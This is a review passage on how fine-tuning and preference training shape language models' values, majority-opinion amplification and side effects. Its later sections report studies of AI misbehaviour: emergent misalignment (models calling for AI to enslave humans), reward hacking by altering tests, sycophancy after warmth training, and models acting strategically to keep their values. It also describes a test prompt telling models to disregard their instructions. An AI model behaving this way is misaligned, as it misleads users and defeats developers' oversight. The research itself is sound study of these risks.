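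SimPO's loss keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart even after the chosen one leads by the target margin. With γ at 0.5, the weight on a pair is 0.62 when the answers score the same and still 0.50 when the chosen one leads by exactly the margin. The drift times suggest that many of the SimPO runs ended before the model's values had settled. On six topics in the support version, support came close to its highest or lowest point only after more than three quarters of training. On immigration, this happened at the end of training according to the full results, although the main text gives a drift time of 0.34. SimPO's learning rate was a twentieth of DPO's, so a comparison at equal rates might look quite different.

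Bhatia and colleagues also say that tests with several values of β confirmed their unusual claim about DPO, that a smaller β keeps the model nearer to the reference. The DPO loss implies the opposite. Let h be the chosen answer's log ratio to the reference model minus the rejected answer's. The weight on a pair drops to 1% once β · h reaches about 4.6, which means an h of 46 at β = 0.1 but only 9.2 at β = 0.5. With a larger β, the updates therefore fade while the model is still nearer to the reference. In a short run, a smaller β could keep the model nearer because DPO's first updates are proportional to β, but common optimisers rescale updates, which largely removes this effect. If the reported results are correct, the cause is probably how the runs went, so the results aren't a good reason to lower β to preserve a model's values.

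### Gemini with and without its later training

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers ran a much larger test, which they published as an informal update in 2026. They applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

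The comparison covered four kinds of behaviour:

- decisions in single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, and how often the model seemed aware of being tested
- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones
- cheating on a programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm measured by a timing script it couldn't edit
- various behaviours in responses to 50,000 real user prompts

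The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar", which the researchers hadn't expected. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that SFT is a good stage at which to intervene. They warn against extending the claim to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

Bhatia and colleagues cite this as a sign that their finding applies to safety more broadly. The result is consistent with their finding, but the comparison measured rates of particular behaviours, not stances or rankings of values. Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in which requests they refuse. The researchers also say that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms, and false alarms that occur equally in both models make them look more alike. The result also doesn't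 separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. If Gemini's SFT examples came from an earlier model, SFT could be passing on what that model had learned in reinforcement learning.

### Honesty and kindness during preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a conflict from ordinary conversation. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model must choose one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

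Psychologists had already built a mathematical model of how people choose in this situation. The probability of a reply u is proportional to exp(α · U(u)), where α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best reply and

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre.

U_inf is higher when the listener can work out the true rating from the reply. U_soc is higher when the reply suggests a better rating, making the listener feel good. U_pre is higher when the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights ω from the language models' choices.

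Eight training runs covered every combination of two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two preference-training methods (DPO and PPO). Each run began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers. Measurements of the weights at regular intervals during preference training showed the largest shifts in the first quarter.

The starting model affected the trained model's values more than the dataset or the algorithm did. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did throughout, and the runs didn't converge. But the datasets also had different effects, with UltraFeedback leading to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on the listener's feelings.

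Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama to the base models and their pretraining data. The experiment can't establish that, because both starting models were "Instruct" versions that their developers had already post-trained. It does show that whatever a model has learned before a new round of training tends to persist. PPO and DPO gave mostly similar results, perhaps because each ran for only one pass through the data and the reward model for PPO had been trained partly on the same two datasets.

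The datasets' influence also matters for the value gap. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF are the same datasets in which Bhatia and colleagues found little difference in political stance. A dataset can evidently have a small gap on abortion and a larger one on whether to spare someone's feelings.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

The clearest evidence that SFT alone doesn't determine a model's values comes from the Olmo 3 model family, whose developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranks the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after pretraining, after SFT on reasoning examples, after SFT on instructions, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT and least during reinforcement learning.

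SFT and DPO both caused large changes in the model's values, but in opposite directions. The base model complied readily with harmful requests. SFT, which included examples designed to teach safety, raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness". DPO lowered them again and raised values like "goal orientation", "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". In one case the model had learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed much of this.

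The last stage may have changed the model's values so little because it used tasks with checkable answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), this stage used a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain why the values stayed stable.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels looked more closely at DPO. They compared the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected answers and calculated how far the average difference pointed towards each value. This predicted the changes in ranking before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.741. However, they suspect their method mostly detected the fall in refusals that accounted for most of the change.

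### Data, instruments or algorithms

The choice of algorithm explains the least. Olmo 3 changed under DPO, but Bhatia and colleagues found little drift with DPO on standard data. A reader of *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* suggested that Olmo changed because part of its DPO set was off-policy, meaning that other models had written the answers. But the synthetic answers in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment and the answers in UltraFeedback were also off-policy, and DPO moved stances a great deal with the synthetic answers and little with UltraFeedback.

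The studies disagree partly because they measure values differently. A fall in refusals reorders many values in the rankings at once but may not register in the stance test. Both studies used data from HH-RLHF, which allows a partial check. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO on this dataset left stances mostly stable. In the Olmo study, DPO on the dataset's harmlessness data, starting from Olmo's SFT checkpoint, shifted the rankings away from safety. The difference in measures may not be the only reason, because the starting models also differed and the rankings still changed on the revised test, which contains no refusals.

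The two measures gave consistent results for SFT on WildChat. Llama-3-3B became more neutral and Olmo became safer, and both changes fit a dataset that contains many refusals from GPT-3.5.

The preference data seem to matter most, but their effect doesn't depend only on the gap between chosen and rejected answers. In the harmlessness data, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet Olmo became less safe because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what it would have written itself. Predicting the effect of preference data therefore requires comparing the chosen and rejected answers with the model's own answers as well as with each other.

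Further experiments in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* show how a model's existing values interact with the training data. The researchers trained Olmo's SFT checkpoint on 16,000 of its DPO pairs, then again with the labels swapped. The swapped labels, which favoured safety, changed the rankings more than the original ones did. Both runs used the same pairs, so the size of the gap between the responses in each pair can't explain the difference. It was easier to push the model further in the direction SFT had taken it than to reverse that direction. In another test, training on only the safer half of WildChat made the model safer than training on the whole dataset, because the other half had counteracted the change.

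On this evidence, SFT often has the largest effect because it comes first, uses a high learning rate and starts from a model that doesn't yet behave like an assistant. A later stage can still change a value if its data consistently favour behaviour that differs from the model's current behaviour.

None of these experiments separates the effect of SFT from the effect any first stage would have. Liu and colleagues vary the order of the later stages in their work on opinion mixtures, but they also always begin with SFT, because the model has to learn the answer format. Olmo 3 would allow a more direct test, because its developers also released versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Ranking the values of those models would show what reinforcement learning does without SFT before it.

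*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead makes SFT as neutral as possible so that the effect of DPO is easier to see. The researchers sampled 50,000 examples from a public SFT collection, had a language model flag any that were relevant to one or more of 66 values, and trained on 19,748 of the rest. This removes explicit lessons about values but can't guarantee a neutral model. In the Olmo study, fine-tuning only on buggy code lowered some safety-related values.

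## How training amplifies majority opinions and whether later training can undo it

If preference data consistently favour one answer, training usually moves the model towards it. Raters often disagree, though, and the trained model may not reproduce their split. If 70% prefer one answer, the model could give that answer 70% of the time or almost always.

### The majority's odds

The exact solution of the penalised objective covers the simplest case. Suppose that the immigration question has two possible answers, A and B, that the reference model gives each of them half the time, and that the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly. If a share q of the raters choose A, the reward difference is ln[q/(1 − q)], and training multiplies the model's odds of A, which start at 1, by the exponential of this difference divided by β. With p for the share of A after training,

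p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β).

The model's odds are therefore the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

| Raters who choose A | Model at β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The model's answers reproduce the raters' split only when β = 1. A larger β brings the split closer to even, and a smaller one exaggerates the majority. Developers often use values much smaller than 1. At the 0.05 that Bhatia and colleagues used for PPO, an answer preferred by just 55% of raters would make up 98% of the model's answers.

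With more than two answers, the winner doesn't need a majority. If 40% of raters like A best, 35% like B best and 25% like C best, and the rewards reproduce these shares, then at β = 0.1 the model gives A 79% of the time.

Training exaggerates the majority view even when optimisation works as intended, because giving the more popular answer more often raises the average reward. On many questions developers want this. If 70% of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, the model should give it every time. The exaggeration is a problem only where the raters' split reflects real differences of opinion.

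### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. They cite Santurkar and colleagues' finding that language models often gave over 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias would remain even with a perfect reward model, whereas other researchers had blamed such results on reward models that overfit or can't represent a diverse population.

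Their main explanation is the reference model, with β as a secondary cause. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds, so they match the raters' only if the reference model is evenly split. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives it 1% of the time. The trained model's odds of giving A are then (1/99) × (7/3), so it gives A in only about 2% of its answers, even though most raters prefer it. The preference that nearly disappears is the one the reference model rarely gives, whether a majority or a minority of raters hold it.

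To show that this happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model. The reference models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that response length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of ½, a response with ten extra tokens is about a thousand times less likely.

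This is therefore weak evidence about opinions. Two essays defending immigration can differ a thousandfold in probability just because one is longer. The combined probability of all the answers that defend immigration matters to users, and Xiao and colleagues didn't measure it.

Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y | x).

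Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives log π(y | x) = r(x, y) + a constant, so each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r). Under the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities match the split in the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching, and they want it only for prompts where the best answer depends on opinion.

The pure version damaged the models' writing. Most possible sequences of tokens are nonsense, and a bonus for variety encourages those too. OPT-1.3B's perplexity (lower values indicate more natural text) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. One of the Llama model's outputs just repeated the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to responses that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

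They judged this version by how far the trained model's preferences between two responses diverged from the reward model's. At β = 1, the best setting lowered the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining gap is large, since a model that always chose one of two responses that the reward model scored equally would have a divergence of only 0.69. The corrected Llama model's answers were also more than twice as long as before and less varied, contrary to the purpose of the new term.

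Xiao and colleagues report a larger improvement, 41%, for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. For that run, they compared the model with rewards divided by β, arguing that β can correct a badly scaled reward model. If the reward model was already well scaled, the divided rewards themselves exaggerate the majority preference. They also did not compare the trained models with people.

### Training on mixtures of two groups' opinions

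Liu and colleagues tested amplification more directly by controlling how many training examples expressed each side's opinion. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They made eleven versions of the data, in which the share of answers from the first group in each pair ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained on half of the survey questions, each in 25 reworded versions, and tested on the other half.

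With a 60% share for the first group, SFT trained the model to reproduce that group's answer in 60% of the examples and the other group's answer in the rest. DPO treated the first group's answer as the preferred one in 60% of the pairs. In GRPO, the model wrote eight responses to a prompt, and a single random draw with a 60% chance of picking the first group decided which group's answer would be rewarded in all eight. DPO used a β of 0.1, and GRPO had no KL penalty.

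Liu and colleagues applied five sequences of these methods to three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the last stage usually started from a model that favoured neither group. The table averages the amplification scores, in percentage points, over the three models and the three pairs of groups. Given the mixtures the study included, the highest possible score is 25.

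| Sequence | Questions covered in training | Lowest and highest | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

On average, every sequence amplified the imbalance on the covered questions. (The full results include one case that didn't, the −5.7 for Qwen on education, although Liu and colleagues say that every case did.) When 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72 after SFT alone and 0.75 after SFT and DPO. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, it reached 0.74 only when 80% of the examples gave that answer.

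Training also shifted answers to questions it didn't cover, but by less. The negative scores mean that agreement stayed closer to 50% than the mixture did. Agreement followed the mixture mainly when the mixture was between 30% and 70%, and levelled off outside that range.

Amplification on the covered questions persisted with other random seeds and with instruction-tuned starting models. It also persisted after SFT on data with five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions.

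### Where the results depart from the formula

With β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, the formula would give 98% of the probability to an answer favored by a 60% majority. DPO should then have made Llama side with the larger group on practically every question, but its agreement was only 0.75. Chance may explain part of the difference. If the two groups' answers were distributed at random over the 25 versions of each question, the larger group would have had fewer labels than the smaller one on about 15% of the questions. Training also made only three passes over at most 2,500 examples, so it may have stopped well short of the formula's exact solution.

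GRPO departs from the theory even more, since the two sequences that ended in it amplified majority opinions the least. In theory, without a penalty, always giving the more popular answer earns the highest average reward, even if the raters split 51 to 49.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. If a model already picks the same option nearly every time, all eight responses earn about the same reward and GRPO has little to learn from. DPO makes models more confident in their answers, which would explain why GRPO had the smallest effect after DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a paper about confident factual errors, reports that probabilities sharpen in a similar way at each stage from base model to SFT to DPO.

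If this explanation is right, the last stage may have moved the model only part of the way towards the majority opinion, and a longer run might have moved it further. The low scores therefore wouldn't mean that GRPO preserves minority opinions.

### Why supervised fine-tuning amplifies too

SFT has neither a reward nor a β, so the formula doesn't apply to it. If a share q of the examples give answer A, and the model gives A with probability p, the average loss is

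−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p).

This is lowest when p = q, so a model that learned the data perfectly would reproduce the mixture. Yet SFT had one of the highest amplification scores.

Much of this amplification probably comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most likely option and so can make a model that accurately reproduces the mixture look as if it amplifies the majority. The models' confidence fits this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT on a balanced mixture and close to 1 after SFT on one group's answers alone.

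When Liu and colleagues computed agreement from the full answer probabilities instead, amplification fell for every sequence, most of all for SFT, but remained positive. That check isn't decisive, because the alternative score measures whether the model's probabilities are closer to one group's survey responses than to the other's. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question, and that a model trained on a 60% mixture says yes with a probability of 60%. The model has copied its data exactly, but its agreement with Democrats on this question is the maximum of 1.0, because the Democrats' 55% lies between the model's 60% and the Republicans' 45%.

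Neither score can therefore show whether SFT makes the model's probabilities favor the majority more than the training data does. Comparing the average probability of each group's answer with that group's share of the data would answer this. The effect on users depends on how the developer has the model choose its answers. Always giving the most likely answer would amplify the majority view, while sampling from the probabilities would produce answers closer to the training mixture.

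### Reasoning before answering

In separate runs, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the SFT and DPO data, with 60 to 120 words supporting whichever answer each example required. Agreement then followed the mixture almost one to one, and amplification became slightly negative for the sequences that ended in DPO.

Liu and colleagues don't establish why. The argument the model writes before answering may determine its answer. After reasoning, confidence was close to 1 at every mixture, so the model had effectively decided before it chose an option. If the side it argues for varies from question to question in rough proportion to the training data, its choices will too. The models still learned the imbalance, since those trained on a mixture dominated by one group mostly sided with that group.

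### Opinions or option numbers

Rewording the instructions made little difference to the results. But when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options and kept the numbers in place, the trend usually reversed as well, so that more Democratic training examples led to fewer Democratic answers. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the trend, much more after DPO or GRPO than after SFT alone.

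The models had evidently learned partly which number to output, not only which opinion to express. This could also explain some of the shift on questions the training didn't cover. For example, evangelicals' majority answer had the higher number on 67% of the training questions about religion, so a general tendency to choose higher numbers would look like agreement with evangelicals. Instruction-tuned models that hadn't been through this training also changed many of their answers when the order was reversed, so this sensitivity to order isn't specific to these experiments.

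Majority answers also represent a group's opinions only roughly. On many of the questions, Democrats and Republicans responded in similar proportions and differed only in which option was most common. A model with an agreement of 0.9 has learned the most common Democratic answers, but it may be no better than before at representing the many Democrats who chose other answers.

### Reversing a learned preference

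To test whether further training can remove a preference, Liu and colleagues used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version further on all eleven mixtures. The table shows the results for the two versions that had learned only one party's answers. "Balanced" means agreement between 0.4 and 0.6, and the percentages are the Democratic share of the new data.

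| Further training | Starting from only Republican answers | Starting from only Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Balanced at 50% | Balanced at 50% |
| DPO | Republican up to 60%, balanced at 70%, Democratic from 80% | Republican up to 30%, Democratic from 40% |
| GRPO | Republican at every mixture | Balanced up to 20%, Democratic from 30% |

A second round of SFT restored balance from every starting point, bringing the Democratic share to between 40% and 60%. The same was true of Qwen and OLMo. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and removing a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing opinions.

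The mathematics explains this contrast well. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the new data, wherever the model started. DPO multiplies the model's existing odds by a factor that depends on the labels. When the labels are evenly split, that factor is 1, so the odds don't change. By the formula, a model giving the Democratic answer 1% of the time needs about 61% Democratic labels to reach 50% at β = 0.1. In the experiment, it took about 70%.

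GRPO left the Republican model Republican even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. Like PPO, it can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and this model's agreement with Democrats was 0.00. When the starting model was less extreme, GRPO restored balance about as reliably as DPO.

Sequences that added both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to reverse. With DPO before GRPO, no final mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo. With GRPO before DPO, the same was true for 3 versions of Llama, 7 of Qwen and none of OLMo, so the effect of the order depends on the model.

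Two features of the design make these sequences look more resistant than they otherwise might. The middle stage used the same mixture as the first, so the model was trained on the preference twice before the last stage, which was meant to remove it. The learning rate for SFT was also forty times that for DPO and GRPO, so a second round of SFT could overwrite more of the earlier training.

Developers therefore face a trade-off. SFT gives the most predictable control over a preference but is among the methods that amplify majority opinions most. SFT followed by DPO and GRPO amplifies them least and retains the most of an earlier preference. These effects could both be because the last stage of the sequence changes the model relatively little.

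This resistance is a by-product of how the algorithms update a model, but other researchers have found that a model with information about its training can sometimes act strategically to keep its existing values.

### Equal scores, unequal stability

Two models can have similar agreement scores and still react differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues trained 297 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the party questions, varying the sequence and the mixture at each stage. They then tried to push each version towards the opposing party's answers in five ways:

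- *Endorsement*: the prompt mentions the opposing answer, for example as the choice of most people or of researchers.
- *Override*: the prompt tells the model to disregard its instructions and output the number of the opposing answer.
- *Steering*: the researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations that points towards the opposing party's answers.
- *Halving*: they undo half of the change that the last training stage made to the model's parameters.
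- *Fine-tuning*: they train the model on 40 more examples with the opposing party's answers.

The flip rate is the share of answers matching the model's favoured party that switch to the opposing party's answer. The table shows average flip rates for models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, grouped by what they favoured after the first.

| After the first stage | Models | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Halving | Fine-tuning |
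|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 20 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Neither party | 15 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Republicans | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Models that began without a preference were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Those that began by favouring Republicans hardly responded to prompts, even though a later training stage had reversed their preference. This might be because SFT on one party's answers trains a model to answer confidently, while contradictory examples make it less confident, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

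Changing the parameters gave a very different result. Halving the last update flipped 59% of the answers of models that had started out Republican, and almost none of the answers of those that had favoured Democrats throughout. For the first group, the rate was 94% when the last stage was DPO and 38% when it was SFT. Much of the Republican preference had evidently remained in the parameters after the later training. In models with three training stages, the 40 extra examples also flipped more answers when the preference had been reversed (83%) than when it had stayed the same (28%).

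A developer who tested only the models' current answers would see little sign of this difference. But the groups aren't perfectly matched, because "favouring Democrats" covers every agreement score above 0.6. Some of the variation in flip rates may therefore reflect how strong the final preference was. Some other groups, such as models that ended up balanced after two stages, contained only two to four models. In Qwen and OLMo, flip rates depended on earlier training in much the same way for every intervention except steering.

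## How teaching one value changes others

Most of the experiments so far measured only the value that the training data targeted. But developers train models on whole answers, and an answer that shows empathy may also be polite, cautious or quick to agree. Training for one value can therefore unintentionally change others.

### Preference data sorted by value

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested how teaching one value changes others, using 15 values that ranged from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. They combined four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and had a small Mistral model list the values in every answer. For this they used a prompt that Huang and colleagues had written for Claude's conversations. For each value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it, and swapped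 the labels where necessary so that this answer was always marked as preferred. The subsets ranged from 66,509 pairs for empathy to 637 for violence.

Arora and colleagues had to swap about half the labels, because the original labels favoured the answer that expressed the value in only 36% to 52% of these pairs, depending on the value. On average, then, the four datasets don't favour empathy or honesty as such, which fits the small value gap that Bhatia and colleagues found.

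Three people checked 100 answers from each subset, choosing for each answer from the target value and three others. On average, at least one person saw the target value in 77% of the answers. The figure was 99% for violence but only 38% for empathy, perhaps because people expect an assistant to be empathetic and notice it only when an answer is unusually so. This test is lenient because only one of the three people has to see the value, so the empathy subset probably contains many answers that most people would find ordinary.

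Arora and colleagues then trained eight open models on each subset with DPO. They collected answers to 6,360 prompts, such as requests for an essay or "a bad rap", about 212 political issues, and had the Mistral model list the values in these answers too. They also tried a system prompt telling the model to express the value, with and without the training. The table shows how often the target value appeared on average.

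| Models | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| 2 models after SFT | 2.9% | 29.7% | 4.1% | 34.6% |
| 3 fully post-trained models | 2.8% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 42.2% |

In the models that had already been through post-training, DPO alone barely raised the target value, while the instruction raised it a lot. Arora and colleagues mostly measured side effects with training and the instruction combined, so in these models, much of the effect described below could come from an instruction that a developer can delete rather than a lasting change in the model.

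Lowering β led to stronger expression of most values, as expected from the penalised objective. With training and prompt combined, fairness appeared in 39% of answers at β = 0.9 and in 82% at β = 0.01. Deception appeared in fewer than 10% of answers at every setting.

### Side effects on other values, safety and tone

Related values often appeared together. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for justice expressed fairness, and those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency. Some of this overlap comes from labeling, since "creativity" and "innovation" can describe the same sentence. Empathy or understanding was also among the five most frequent values for 11 of the 15 targets in the post-trained models, so part of the overlap reflects how these models usually write.

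Models sometimes expressed the opposite of the value they were meant to express. Post-trained models meant to express deception most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding, and those meant to express violence most often expressed respect. Arora and colleagues attribute this to earlier safety training taking precedence. Deception did become the most frequent value in base models, which have had no safety training.

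The effect on safety was harder to predict from the names of the values. On 500 harmful requests, models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models, and models trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception, probably because refusals are rarely creative. When only one of two answers to a harmful request is creative, it will usually be the one that complies, so rewarding creativity also rewards compliance.

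Training models for any of the 15 values made their language more human-like. Arora and colleagues measured this with a test that covers 14 behaviours, such as claiming emotions or a personal history. Training for every value increased expressions of empathy and validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate). Training one Mistral model for open-mindedness produced the largest increase in empathy and emotion, and training it for humour led it to claim to have a physical body. Expressions of desire were the only behaviour that became rarer in every case.

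Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic. Their evidence is stronger for validation than for flattery, because a model can acknowledge that someone is upset without agreeing with them. It is also unclear whether the values caused the increase. They compared each trained model with the same model before value training, and the increase appeared for honesty, privacy and violence alike, so it might come from something all the training subsets share, such as their conversational style. Training a model on randomly selected pairs from the same datasets would help settle this.

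### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer tone leads models to agree with false statements. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions, which told GPT-4o to reassure the user and validate their feelings but keep every factual detail the same. They then used SFT to train five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

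The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with verifiable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, so the increases of 10 to 30 points mentioned in the abstract must come from particular models and conditions. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

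| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief, but they also made about 7 points more when the user stated no belief. The user's belief therefore induced about 4 of the 11 points, and the rest of the increase isn't sycophancy.

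Three results suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, so they hadn't generally become less capable. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

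Arora and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in their own models, which they contrast with the warm models. They suggest that existing preference data, which researchers built partly to improve question answering, do less damage than synthetic rewrites. But the results differ less than this contrast implies, because both studies found little change on the standard knowledge and mathematics tests. The warm models made errors in free-text answers, most often when the user was sad or mistaken, and Arora and colleagues didn't test accuracy under those conditions. A developer who relied on standard tests could miss this kind of change, much as OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

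### Emergent misalignment

Harmful training examples can have much broader effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers didn't point out the flaws.

The trained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, while others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*. They asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. It scored 20% of the answers as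 misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Several control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Training on secure code in the same format didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough.
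- Training on the same insecure code didn't produce it either if the user had explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but didn't make it malicious when asked harmless questions. The models trained on insecure code had the reverse pattern, and typically still refused explicit requests for harm.

Harmful data other than code can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences from a copy of GPT-4o that they had instructed to be "evil and misaligned". The training data left out that instruction but included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. These models gave misaligned answers mostly when a question had the same format as the training data. Other researchers found that models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after training on bad medical advice,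 risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

Stopping training early doesn't seem to help. In a Qwen coding model, misalignment began to exceed the level in the secure-code control after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at its intended task. Mixing in good examples works better. In one study that Betley and colleagues review, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure for misalignment to appear, and a short round of training on harmless examples afterwards reduced it, even when those examples came from a different field.

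A model can also produce the harmful examples itself. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to get a high reward without doing what the developer intended, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns to do this can also become misaligned on unrelated tasks. This is in one way more worrying than the insecure-code experiment, because nobody has to write bad examples. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever loopholes the model finds.

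### Does training select a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation. It argues that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The paper predicts that training on a request and its answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

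Suppose, as an invented example, that a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer would slip a flaw into 80% of answers and an honest one into 2%. By Bayes' rule, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 80/2 = 40, so the probability rises to 29% after one example and 94% after two. If the user asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it equally often, so the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the example shows why the same code could have different effects depending on whether the user asked for the flaw.

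That contrast is the best evidence for the account. Developers can apply it through *inoculation prompting*, adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour no longer suggests a bad character. Marks and colleagues also cite a model that, after researchers trained it to use archaic bird names, gave the number of US states as 38, as a person from the 19th century might. The warm models also fit the account, since people often soften the truth to comfort a friend.

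Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model too, as one would expect if the characters come from pretraining. This finding also means the effect doesn't depend on safety training.

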